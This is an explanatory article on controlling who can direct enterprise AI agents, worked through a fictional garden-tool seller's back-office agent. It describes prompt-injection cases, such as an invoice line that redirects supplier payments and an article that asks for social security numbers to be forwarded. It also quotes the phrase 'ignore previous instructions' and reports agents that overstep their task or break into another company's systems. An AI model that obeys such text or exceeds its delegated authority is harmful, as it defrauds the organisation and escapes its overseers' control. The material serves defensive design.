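# Controlling who can direct AI agents in an enterprise

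## What an enterprise agent is and who can reach it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A plain chatbot produces an answer and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent can also send commands to other systems, such as to search a mailbox, issue a refund or send a message. Companies use agents to answer customers, process invoices, write code and look things up in internal records. Controlling who can direct an agent means deciding which people may give it instructions, by which routes, and how much it may do for each of them. Ordinary business software has much of this control built in, since a clerk whose screen has no payroll button can't open payroll. An agent, by contrast, takes requests in everyday language, which can reach it from many places, including the inbox.

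OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, compares three ways of processing the same invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and vendor record, notices unusual details, and decides whether to go ahead or ask someone. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops at any input outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and the correspondence around it, chooses among its tools, and adapts when something is missing. The agent might find that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and try to renew it so that the invoice work can continue. Even if the vendor is approved and the amount is under the limit, renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. In the same situation, OpenAI expects the employee to recognise the new commitment and escalate it, and the conventional software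 to stop. This example involves no attacker, but an agent that fills the gaps in a request this freely gives a good deal of influence to whoever words the request.

### A company and its agent

Suppose a mail-order seller of garden tools, Veldmark, has one agent for its back office. The agent reads the support mailbox and customer cases. It can also read payroll, refund up to 5,000 euros, change the bank account into which Veldmark pays a supplier, and send email. Veldmark has one agent for all of this because the support team wanted help issuing refunds, the finance team wanted help with payroll queries and supplier records, and one agent with all the connections was quicker to set up than two.

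A support clerk at Veldmark may read cases and refund up to 200 euros. A finance manager may also read payroll and refund up to 5,000 euros. Neither job includes changing a supplier's payout account, but the agent can do it. Customers and suppliers write to Veldmark by email and through a form on its website, so people outside the company supply much of what the agent reads.

### What happens when a request arrives

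Suppose the clerk types into the staff chat that the customer in case 4471 received broken shears and should get her money back. The software that takes in this message is the harness, which connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. From there the work goes round in a loop:

1. The harness receives the clerk's request.
2. It assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read on this pass: Veldmark's standing instructions, the clerk's message, a description of each tool, and anything that earlier passes returned.
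3. The model proposes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its values. Here that might be "refund", "case 4471" and "38 euros".
4. The harness runs the call against the payment system under some credential, such as a key or a temporary token.
5. The result goes back into the context, and the model either proposes another call or writes a reply to the clerk.

Even this small job takes two passes, because the agent has to read case 4471 before it can refund anything. On the second pass, the context contains both the clerk's request and the customer's email, which is part of the case.

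*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes the same cycle. It treats the tool call as the moment that matters for security, since that is when a plan in text becomes an action on another system. Under its definition, any request from the model that causes an outside system to retrieve, change, compute or transmit information is an action, so looking up a salary needs permission just as paying a refund does. The review cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A growing share of them take actions.

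None of the five steps checks the 38 euros against the clerk's limit of 200. If the clerk had asked for 3,000, the same steps could have run to the end, because the agent's own limit is 5,000. Veldmark would have to add that check somewhere. A harness may impose its own restrictions, but OpenAI cautions that having one doesn't guarantee isolation, because what an agent can reach depends on the machine it runs on, the credentials and tools it has, and the permissions that other systems enforce.

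### The parties

The model provider trains the model and usually runs it. The deploying organisation, here Veldmark, uses the agent and is responsible for what it does. Some companies run the harness themselves and others leave that to the provider. According to OpenAI, a company that leaves it to the provider is still responsible for deciding who may invoke the agent, which data it may reach and when it needs approval. An administrator does this work day to day by writing the standing instructions, connecting the tools and issuing the credentials.

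An authorised user is someone with a right to what they ask of the agent. An unauthorised insider is someone within the organisation who can reach the agent but lacks that right. These labels depend on the request as well as the person. The clerk who asks for a 150-euro refund is an authorised user, but becomes an unauthorised insider when asking what the finance manager earns, even if only out of curiosity. An outsider is anyone outside the organisation whose messages or documents can reach the agent, such as a customer with a complaint, a supplier with an invoice or a fraudster posing as either.

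Security writers also use the term "principal", which for the purpose of control means a person or organisation whose instructions the agent should act on, within set limits. Veldmark is a principal of its agent, and so are the clerk and the finance manager. Surapani and colleagues use the word more broadly and arrange principals in five layers: the human user, the deploying organisation, the main agent, any helper agents it starts, and the systems that execute the calls. In their scheme, legitimate authority comes from the human user, and every later action should stay within what that person delegated. But a user may ask for something the organisation forbids, and the organisation may connect a tool that a particular user has no right to use. For example, the clerk has no right to use Veldmark's payroll connection.

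### Channels

A channel is any route by which text reaches the agent, such as chat, email, a web form, a ticket or a shared document. A channel is open if people the organisation has not vetted can write to it. Veldmark has two open channels, the support mailbox and the web form, and could hardly serve customers without them.

| Who | Channel | Direct instruction, or only text that the agent reads? |
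|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Standing instructions and settings | Direct instruction |
| Finance manager | Staff chat, after signing in | Direct instruction, including payroll and refunds up to 5,000 euros |
| Support clerk | Staff chat, after signing in | Direct instruction, for cases and refunds up to 200 euros |
| Employee with no role in support or finance | Staff chat, if Veldmark leaves it open to all staff | Direct instruction, with no right to payroll, cases or refunds |
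| Customer | Support mailbox, web form | Only text that the agent reads |
| Supplier | Support mailbox, web form | Only text that the agent reads |
| Stranger | Support mailbox, web form | Only text that the agent reads |

The right-hand column records what Veldmark intends, but the model receives the administrator's rules, the clerk's request and a stranger's email as text in one context. Surapani and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the inbox, which the agent needs permission to read but which also contains text from people who may have no authority at all. They propose keeping one map of who passed authority to whom and a separate map of where each piece of text came from, and checking both before a tool call runs. Veldmark's customers appear nearly everywhere on its map of text, even though they are not on its map of authority.

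Some messages don't fit a single row of the table. The clerk may paste a customer's email into the staff chat and ask for a summary, so an outsider's words reach the agent through a channel that only staff can use. An employee can write to the support mailbox like anybody else. If Veldmark put a chat window on its website, customers could instruct the agent directly, and Veldmark would have to decide what each of them may ask for.

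### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. Authorisation decides whether that party may have a given action done on a given resource. When the clerk signs in to the staff chat with a company account, Veldmark authenticates the clerk. Veldmark does not authorise the clerk to see payroll, however certain it is of the clerk's identity.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication from authorisation because they fail in different ways. Suppose a fraudster signs in with the finance manager's stolen password and obtains a refund of 4,000 euros. Authentication has failed, and a better password system would help prevent this. Authorisation has not failed, because the real finance manager is allowed that refund. If the clerk signs in honestly and obtains the same refund, authentication has worked but authorisation has failed, so a better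 password system would not help.

Agents add a second identity to check. When the agent queries payroll, its valid credential shows that the query comes from Veldmark's agent, but not whom the agent is asking for. As OpenAI puts it, "A runtime credential is not task authority". If the payroll system checks only the agent's credential, the clerk gets the answer meant for the finance manager. The agent is then what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. OpenAI therefore recommends that a request for access show who or what is acting, on whose behalf, for what purpose and within what bounds, in a form that another system can verify and audit.

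Veldmark often can't be sure who wrote a message in the support mailbox, or that the sender has the right to direct the agent. A genuine supplier, for example, may ask Veldmark to update the supplier's bank details, but it has no right to make the change itself through the agent.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as material for its task but treats as an instruction. It can succeed because the model receives the request and the material in the same context. OpenAI warns that a retrieved document may shape behaviour there as directly as a user's instructions.

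At Veldmark, the injected text could be a line at the foot of a supplier's invoice telling the reader to record a new bank account before doing anything else. The clerk asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and the agent reads the invoice and then proposes a tool call that changes the payout account. The clerk didn't ask for this change and may not notice it. OpenAI describes a similar case from programming, in which a developer asks an agent to fix a bug and text in the code repository tells the agent to install an unapproved component and disable a security test.

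Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a way around authorisation, because it lets someone without authority use the authority of the user whose task the agent is doing. In the invoice example, the injected text gives its writer more than the clerk's authority, because the clerk had no right to change the account either.

### How common such agents are

Survey results vary widely, largely because the surveys count different things and ask different people. The most useful here is a survey of 196 financial firms by two UK regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, because it asked how much autonomy the agents have and neither regulator sells agents. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 80% of the firms already deploy AI agents and another 14% plan to within a year. Only 2%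 reported agents with broad autonomy. Most of the agents recommend actions, and people decide whether to take them and carry them out. Fewer than 10% of the firms expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

Financial firms are not representative of business in general. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35% of businesses with 10 or more employees used any AI technology in June 2026, and 18% used large language models. Agents need a language model, so at most about 18% of these businesses use agents, by their own account. The ONS adds that surveys that take a top-down view of the whole firm produce higher figures, and that larger firms generally report more use. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), McKinsey's annual survey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations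 with revenue above a billion dollars reported scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share for smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

Many companies that have agents are still at an early stage of using them. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of 501 US business leaders in which 42% of organisations were testing small numbers of agents, 43% were expanding their use and 15% had reached full production. These shares add up to 100%, which leaves out companies without agents, so the survey shows how far adopters have progressed but little about how common agents are. The trade publisher PYMNTS found in November 2026 that 89% of large US companies use agentic AI, but only 20% would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently.

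By these figures, Veldmark's agent, which can pay refunds and change bank accounts, has more freedom than most. An agent that read the support mailbox and drafted replies for a person to send would be much more typical. It would still read whatever outsiders wrote, and it might still have access to sensitive records. OpenAI points out that requiring approval before such an agent's message is sent does not change the fact that the agent has already read the record, or stop the information from leaving by another route the agent is allowed to use.

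## Why exposure to the wrong people is a distinct risk

An employee with no access to payroll may still be able to get payroll figures by sending a message to an agent that has it. The case for treating this as a risk of its own rests on four premises:

1. The agent holds powers that many of the people who can reach it lack.
2. It acts on ordinary language, and text that it merely reads can work as a request.
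3. The text does not establish who is speaking or what that person may ask for.
4. Many of the agent's actions take effect before anyone else decides on them.

If all four conditions hold, anyone who can reach the agent can gain some of its authority, regardless of what the company's access rules allow that person to do. All four hold at Veldmark. Its agent can read payroll data that the support clerk isn't allowed to see. A stranger's email enters the same context as the clerk's request, and anyone can sign an email with a supplier's name. Once the model proposes a refund, the harness sends it to the payment system without anyone's approval.

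The conclusion is only that reaching the agent *can* confer authority, since the model may refuse or the message may never enter its context. Veldmark could also intervene by making any of the premises false. If the agent never had more power than the person asking, nobody would gain by misdirecting it. If a second person had to confirm every action, tricking the agent would produce only a proposal.

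### Hardy's compiler

The confused deputy problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an event from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how customers used the programming language. Tymshare gave it a licence to write files in SYSX so that it could update the statistics file kept there.

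The company's billing records were in SYSX too. One user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the output overwrote the billing records. The user had not stolen a password, and the operating system had applied its rule correctly.

Hardy found a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler could have refused to write output outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send it elsewhere. It could have refused to write to anything in SYSX, but some people might have had legitimate access to that directory. It could have refused to write to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and programmers would have had to revise the compiler for each new one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct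 until Tymshare added the licence. The rules for opening a file grew until they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence, and could not specify which one a request relied on. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not give one to the compiler.

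Hardy also warned that any other solution would have to protect the statistics file. The compiler needed to write to that file, so even if Tymshare had moved the billing records somewhere safe, a user could still have named the statistics file and destroyed it instead. Veldmark has the same difficulty. It could stop its agent from changing payout accounts, because neither the clerk nor the finance manager needs the agent to do this. It can't so easily remove the agent's access to payroll, because the finance team uses it. As long as the agent can read payroll for the finance manager, the clerk can ask for it too.

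### The payroll request in formal terms

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the confused deputy problem as a condition that a company can check. Its premise is that whether an action is safe depends on its context. The same request to delete a file may be housekeeping if it comes from the file's owner but sabotage if it comes from a stranger.

They represent a company's permissions as a set of pairs, R. If the pair (a, b) is in R, then a may access or influence b. The agent has pairs of its own. A confused deputy attack occurs when an authenticated user starts a task and the agent then accesses a resource for which

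(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R,

where ∈ means "is in" and ∉ means "is not in". In other words, the user has no right to the resource and the agent has. The example that Siu and colleagues give is a signed-in user who asks to see all employee salaries, which is very close to Veldmark's case. There, (clerk, payroll) is not in R and (agent, payroll) is, so the agent becomes a confused deputy if it runs the clerk's query. The clerk's motive makes no difference to this, and neither does the wording. An honest question meets the condition as fully as a clever trick.

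The same condition shows what each member of Veldmark's staff could gain by asking:

| Person | What the agent can do that this person may not |
|---|---|
| Finance manager | Change a supplier's payout account |
| Support clerk | Read payroll, refund more than 200 euros, change a supplier's payout account |
| Employee with no role in support or finance | Read payroll and customer cases, refund any amount up to 5,000 euros, change a supplier's payout account |

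Even the finance manager is an unauthorised insider for one of the agent's powers. The notation fits refunds less well than payroll, because a pair records whether the clerk may use the payment system but not up to what amount, so Veldmark would have to treat refunds above 200 euros as a separate resource. Another limitation is that the framework covers one agent acting for one user, and Siu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully address agents that serve several people with different rights. Veldmark's agent serves several people, so Veldmark would need to apply the condition separately to each request.

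Even so, this check is practical. It needs the asker's identity and a list of permissions, and most companies already keep both. Outsiders are harder to handle. A stranger who writes to the support mailbox is not the authenticated user whose task the agent is doing, so Siu and colleagues treat the stranger's message separately, as indirect prompt injection. An action counts as the result of such an attack only if the instruction behind it came from an unauthenticated source and the action does not serve the user's task.

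The invoice with an instruction to record a new bank account meets both conditions if the clerk only asked for a summary of the mail. A customer's email asking Veldmark to reply to her work address also comes from an unauthenticated source. But if the clerk has asked the agent to answer the customer, the agent is right to use that address because doing so serves the task. A filter that blocked every outside instruction would block her request too.

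Applying this test requires working out which text caused the model to propose the action. Siu and colleagues call that an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The test is also awkward for actions that serve the task but take a detail from an unauthenticated source. In one example, a user asks an agent to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains an instruction about which of the user's payment methods to use. Siu and colleagues count this as a violation even though paying serves the task. Yet their combined formula accepts an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, so a separate condition on which information may flow where would have to catch the recipe page's instruction. At Veldmark, the equivalent would be a clerk who wants to issue a refund, and an email filed under case 4471 in which a fraudster posing as the customer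 asks for the money to go to a different card.

### How an agent differs from the compiler

Surapani and colleagues list three differences between agents and the classic confused deputy. One is that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on everything in its prompt. Tymshare's programmers could repeat the user's command and get the same result. Veldmark might see the agent refuse the payroll question in ten tests, but the clerk could still get the figures on the eleventh attempt by phrasing the question differently or because an earlier message changed the context.

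Authority also passes through a longer chain with agents. Hardy's compiler drew on two sources of authority within one computer system. An agent's authority may come from the user and the deploying organisation, then pass through a main agent and a helper agent before it reaches the payment system. Surapani and colleagues trace how a limit can get lost along the way. A user asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The main agent passes the request to a finance helper without mentioning that the job was only to read. The payment system then receives a valid credential and pays. It can identify the caller but can't detect that a line in an email led to the call. Ordinary business systems also pass requests along chains of programs, so this is more a difference of degree.

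For outsiders, the most important difference is that the hostile request arrives in content the agent reads. Tymshare's user had to run the compiler and type the name of the billing file. Someone who wants to misdirect Veldmark's agent doesn't need to run it or even have an account. They can put the request in a message, which the agent reads when the clerk asks for the morning's mail.

### Whether this is just access control

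A sceptical administrator might say that Veldmark has simply given one program too many permissions, an old mistake with a known remedy, and much of this is right. Siu and colleagues describe their set of permissions as ordinary access control adapted to agents. Surapani and colleagues claim originality only for applying existing security principles together.

Companies have given programs broad permissions for decades, usually without giving every clerk access to payroll, partly because the programs were fixed. Surapani and colleagues describe a conventional service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, as running a stable program against resources chosen in advance. Veldmark's old refund screen may well have connected to the payment system with an account that could pay out far more than 200 euros, but a clerk couldn't exploit this because the screen had no way to enter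 such a request. The screen's design restricted access, even though nobody had written it down as an access rule. When Veldmark replaces the screen with an agent that accepts any sentence, that restriction disappears, and a clerk may be able to use any permission the account has.

The administrator's remedy also works better against insiders than outsiders. Suppose Veldmark limits the agent to the rights of whoever is asking. The clerk then can't use it to read payroll, but a stranger's email could still steer the agent while it works for the clerk. The stranger could then use the clerk's rights, which include reading customer cases and refunding up to 200 euros. Those rights are much narrower than the agent's full powers, but the stranger isn't entitled to any of them.

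### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

All public-facing software takes input from strangers, and programmers have dealt with a very similar problem before. Many programs send commands to their databases in a language called SQL. Suppose Veldmark's website looks up an order by pasting whatever the customer types into a SQL command. A customer who types a fragment of SQL instead of an order number can change what the command does, and perhaps extract the whole customer list. This attack is called SQL injection. Programmers now prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so that the database treats the text as a value to look up even if it contains SQL.

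In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that it is dangerous to expect prompt injection in agents to have the same kind of fix as SQL injection. A database has separate roles for commands and data, so a programmer can enforce the boundary between them. A language model just predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Training can teach it to prioritize some parts of the text, and markers can label other parts as data, but David C regards these methods as attempts to add a distinction between commands and data to a technology that doesn't have one. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of agent security research by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), similarly points out that the model has no built-in, verifiable way to tell which text in its context has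 the authority to give instructions.

Veldmark could use parameterised queries throughout and still have the problem. If text in an invoice misleads the agent into recording a new bank account, the agent sends the supplier database a well-formed command with an account number in the right place, which the database can't distinguish from a legitimate update.

David C's alternative is to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limit what it can do when someone confuses it. He advises designers to assume that, at worst, an attacker could use an agent's tools as if they had direct access to them. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may be a poor use for a language model. He says prompt injection may never have a complete fix, but his claim is about the model, and a company can still put fixed checks around it, as he recommends.

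The history of SQL injection is also less reassuring than "largely solved" suggests. According to David C, these attacks date from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when SQL was a core part of many websites. It took a decade of breaches before safer defaults made them rare, even though SQL injection had a clean technical fix.

### Human clerks fall for tricks too

Fraudsters deceived office workers long before agents existed, for example with forged letters about a supplier's new bank details. Some attacks on agents similarly rely on deception and need no hidden instruction. Xu and colleagues describe attackers who feed an agent false evidence, which it then relies on while pursuing the user's own goal. An email stating "our account number has changed" would be an example, and a tired clerk might believe it as readily as an agent would.

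The argument from the four premises holds even if agents are no more gullible than people. At Veldmark, the larger difference between a clerk and the agent is what each can do once deceived. A clerk who fully believes the forged email still has no authority to change the payout account, and would have to persuade somebody in finance, who might phone the supplier. Veldmark's agent has both the support team's exposure to strangers and the finance team's powers, so whoever deceives it doesn't have to deceive anyone else.

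OpenAI compares an employee, conventional software and an agent doing the same invoice work, and pairs each with a different kind of control. Employees work under approval policies tied to their roles, and conventional software follows fixed validation rules. For agents, OpenAI recommends authority limited to the task, with separate approval for anything beyond it. The comparison doesn't measure how often each goes wrong, but it illustrates that an agent exercises something like an employee's discretion at the speed of software. A deceived employee might send a few bad payments before a colleague notices, while a deceived agent could send many more in the same time.

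Comparing agents with people does give a company some useful ideas. Phoning a supplier on a number already on file protects against a forged email, whether a clerk or an agent read it. A business that has learned to distrust emailed bank details is better prepared to use agents.

### What a better model would change

Surapani and colleagues accept that models propose fewer unauthorised actions when they are trained to rank instructions by source and to prefer secure behaviour. They consider this training a useful first filter but not a sufficient control, because a model's compliance is probabilistic, nobody can verify it against every possible attack, and it leaves no record of why a policy allowed or refused an action. They also point to reward hacking, in which a system learns to satisfy the measure its trainers used while defeating that measure's purpose. They therefore want the final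 decision made outside the model.

A stranger who can send an agent many messages may succeed even if each one is unlikely to work. As a hypothetical example, if each message had an independent 1% chance of misdirecting the agent, the probability that at least one of 100 messages would work is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 0.1% per message, reaching the same probability would take about 1,000 messages. Real attempts aren't independent. Copies of a failed message may all fail, while an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts. Repeated attempts also give the company a chance to notice, and David C suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign. Still, the support mailbox has to accept mail from everybody, so a low success rate is only reassuring if one success would do little harm.

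Better resistance to tricks would help less with the clerk's payroll question, because the clerk isn't using one. The clerk is signed in and asks plainly for something the agent can fetch, and on other days does fetch for the finance manager. Even an excellent model has no basis for refusing unless it receives reliable information about who is asking and what that person is allowed to have. With that information, a better model would probably refuse more reliably, but Veldmark could also enforce the rule in ordinary software instead of relying on the model.

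### Three risks that are easy to confuse with this one

A chatbot without tools can also give the wrong person a bad answer. It might tell a Veldmark customer that she has 90 days to return her shears when she has 30, and Veldmark might decide to honour the mistake. But the answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. According to Xu and colleagues, tools change this because they let a manipulated prompt cause incorrect actions, not just incorrect text. A system that only produces answers can still be harmful. If a chatbot looks up payroll to answer a question, it uses access that the person asking may lack, so the four premises apply to it even though it never moves money.

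A stolen password is different because the thief takes over someone's identity. OpenAI's list of attacks to test for puts stolen authority under identity and delegation abuse and lists prompt injection separately. The two risks can still combine. A thief with the clerk's password could refund at most 200 euros at a time on the old refund screen, but through the agent the same password gives access to payroll and refunds of 5,000 euros. A thief who steals the agent's own key doesn't need to talk to the agent. If the key is fixed and works for whoever holds it, the payment system can't tell the thief from the agent.

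An agent can also exceed its task when nobody has misdirected it, as with the subscription renewal in OpenAI's invoice example. The person who set the task was entitled to set it and no outsider planted the idea, so checking the requester's identity more carefully would not have prevented the renewal. The task limits and separate approval that OpenAI recommends would help, and they would also stop a fraudster who tried to sign Veldmark up for something. In July 2026, during OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the episode as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

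Drift can be hard to distinguish from exposure to the wrong people. Siu and colleagues give the example of a cooking agent that has to order ingredients and adds a new frying pan to the basket because the recipe recommends that brand. They class this as drift because no outside source commanded the purchase. But a manufacturer that knew how the agent behaved could write recipes to exploit it. A practical test is to imagine that only fully authorised people can write anything the agent reads. The agent might still renew the subscription, but the clerk would lose access to payroll and the stranger would lose influence over payout accounts.

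### Reach and blast radius at Veldmark

OpenAI offers three measures of how much an agent could do in the wrong hands. The reachable surface is everything within the agent's range, meaning the records and systems open to it, what it can do with them, and where it can send information. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible despite all enforced controls. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

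Veldmark's reachable surface includes the support mailbox, customer cases, payroll, refunds, supplier accounts and, through email, any address in the world. Its only enforced control is a limit of 5,000 euros per refund. Veldmark's standing instructions may also say that clerks can refund no more than 200 euros, but this doesn't reduce the blast radius by OpenAI's definition, because instructions guide the model but aren't enforced.

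The 5,000-euro limit gives less protection than it seems to. If it applies to each refund and Veldmark has set no daily total, the agent could make 20 refunds totalling 100,000 euros in minutes. The maximum completed effect is then whatever the payment system will pay out before somebody notices. Changing a payout account could be just as costly. Suppose Veldmark owes its largest supplier 80,000 euros at the end of the month and pays automatically. If the agent changes the supplier's account number, the full amount goes to the fraudster without anyone making a further decision. Having the finance manager release each payment by hand helps only if the manager checks the account number as well as the familiar name and the expected amount.

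Payroll is harder to place on the same scale. The agent can read every salary and email the list to an outsider, and Veldmark can't get it back. Neither power looks alarming alone, since the finance team needs the salary figures and the support team needs to email customers. OpenAI warns about this pairing of sensitive data with a way to send it out, and recommends reviewing an agent's powers in combination as well as individually. OpenAI's definition is based on the most consequential outcome, but Veldmark has to judge whether that is an 80,000-euro loss or the disclosure of everybody's pay.

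The table shows what would change if the payment and supplier systems blocked account changes, and refunds above 200 euros, until the finance manager confirmed them outside the agent.

| Possible harm | With present controls | With the finance manager's confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refunds | Up to 5,000 euros each, any number | Up to 200 euros each without confirmation, any number |
| Supplier's money goes to a fraudster | The agent can change the account alone | The agent can only propose the change |
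| Salaries leave the company by email | The agent can send them | The agent can send them |

The reachable surface is the same in both columns because the agent keeps all its connections, but the blast radius is smaller in the second. Veldmark would also need a daily limit on total refunds, because 25 refunds of 200 euros cost as much as one of 5,000. The salaries are as exposed as before. To protect them, Veldmark would have to restrict what the agent can read or where it can send email.

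These measures describe what the agent could do for anyone who manages to direct it, but not how easily a particular person could do so. The clerk may only have to ask, while a stranger has to get the model to follow an instruction it might reject. OpenAI therefore also tells companies to consider which untrusted inputs can influence the agent's plans. Veldmark could reduce this exposure by using two agents after all. A support agent would read the mailbox and make refunds of up to 200 euros. A finance agent would handle payroll and larger refunds, and would accept messages only from the finance team. Together they would have nearly all the present agent's powers, but a stranger's email would reach the finance agent only if someone in finance pasted it in.

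## Whose instructions the model treats as binding

When Veldmark's support clerk asks for payroll figures, the model may refuse before any other control applies. Developers train models to give some instructions more weight than others so that, for example, a customer can't simply tell a sales agent to forget its price list. But the training distinguishes only a few broad roles, and nearly everybody at Veldmark has the same one.

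### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. Each instruction has a level of authority, and an instruction at a higher level overrides those below it. OpenAI calls this the chain of command. If Veldmark built its agent on an OpenAI model, the levels would apply like this:

| Level | Where its instructions come from | Who or what falls here at Veldmark |
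|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, including through system messages | Nobody |
| Developer | The customer that builds on the model | The administrator, through the standing instructions |
| User | The people who use what the customer built | The finance manager, the support clerk and everyone else in the staff chat |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, which even context can override | Nobody |
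| No authority | Quoted text, attachments and whatever tools return | Emails, invoices and case records that the agent fetches |

Root-level rules are mostly prohibitions, such as a ban on contributing to catastrophic risks. OpenAI later described the design as a relatively small set of rules that users and developers can't override, alongside a larger set of defaults. Veldmark may not see every instruction that ranks above its own, because OpenAI can add system messages that its customers don't know about.

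The order of levels has been stable for about a year. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company renamed the top level "Root" and placed it above "System" in September 2025. Updates in December 2025 and August 2026 dealt largely with other matters, such as teenage users, and the notes describe no change to the order.

### How the model should settle a conflict

OpenAI wants the model to proceed roughly as follows:

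1. Gather every instruction that might apply, from the Model Spec and from the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages.
2. Give each instruction the level of the section or message that contains it.
3. Set aside any instruction that conflicts with a higher one, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake.
4. Follow the rest.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer authorises a sales assistant to offer deals on the cars in a catalogue, and a user tells it to ignore previous instructions and sell a car for a dollar. The model should refuse. The developer's instructions don't mention such a sale, so the model has to infer what the developer would want.

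The model itself has to learn to carry out these steps, because no separate program does so. One way to teach it is instruction-hierarchy training, in which the model's developer gives it conversations where instructions of different rank conflict and rewards it for following the higher-ranking one. The Model Spec contains many conversations that show the intended result. In one, a developer asks the model to tutor a school pupil in maths without giving away the answers, and the pupil tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. A compliant model offers to work through the problem together and asks the pupil to suggest an equation. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, so the document is better evidence of the company's aims than of how an agent will behave.

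### Text that has no authority

Veldmark's agent reads its mail through a tool, so under OpenAI's rules an instruction in a supplier's invoice has no authority and counts only as information. The same applies to quoted text and attachments. But a user can give such material some authority, even without saying so. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to add a feature usually expects it to follow the notes in the project's files. OpenAI therefore leaves the model some discretion over instructions in tool results. The model should ignore those unrelated to the task, follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk, and ask about those that the user might have intended but that could do serious damage.

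Suppose the clerk asks the agent to prepare a supplier's invoice for payment. The invoice lists a 30-day payment term and a new bank account. The agent can reasonably follow the payment term, but under OpenAI's rules it should ask about the account. In a similar example from OpenAI, a user asks for a summary of a pasted article on productivity, and the article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The model should write the summary and ask whether the last line was intentional.

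This is a sensible precaution when the user is entitled to decide. At Veldmark, the agent would ask the clerk about the new account, but the clerk has no right to change supplier accounts. A yes would confirm what the clerk wants, but nobody with the authority to approve the change would have done so.

OpenAI also wants agents to work within an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers what the agent may do, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. It suggests recording the scope in a form that other software can enforce, with fields such as permitted tools and maximum cost. Only the original user or the developer may widen the scope, and any helper agents must stay within it. This would help in a shared conversation, because a second employee couldn't expand a job that the first had started. But the clerk could still agree a scope at the outset that exceeded the clerk's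 own rights, unless Veldmark's software checked the scope against those rights.

### Claude's principals

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, takes a broadly similar approach. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude and, by its own account, plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators who build on its models, and end users.

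If Veldmark used Claude, Veldmark would be the operator and its staff would be end users. Its suppliers would be neither, unless Veldmark gave them a way to use the agent directly. The clerk and the finance manager would both be end users, so Veldmark would have to tell the model which of them may see payroll.

### One rank for the whole staff

The chain of command helps Veldmark most when an employee's request contradicts the standing instructions. If those instructions forbid everyone from using the agent to change a supplier's account, a model that follows the chain of command will refuse both the clerk and the finance manager. Payroll is harder because the two should get different answers. The standing instructions could say that only the finance manager may see salaries, but the model would need to be told who is typing because it can't determine that itself. OpenAI notes that a model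 in a customer's application can't even determine whether there is a user separate from the developer.

Employees can also contradict each other. Suppose the finance manager and the clerk share a conversation with the agent. The manager writes that the refund in case 4480 should wait until she has spoken to the customer, and half an hour later the clerk tells the agent to pay it. Both messages have user-level authority, so under OpenAI's third step the later one replaces the earlier. That rule works well when one person changes her mind, but when two people disagree, it lets whoever wrote last decide. OpenAI also tells models to consider the context and the likely intentions of those involved, so a careful model might check before paying, given the manager's request. However, the order of authority alone does not rank the manager above the clerk.

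Veldmark could add a standing instruction that the finance manager's decisions on refunds override the clerk's. This would put the rule at developer level, where neither of them could change it by asking. The model would still need a reliable way to tell their messages apart.

### What the harness tells the model

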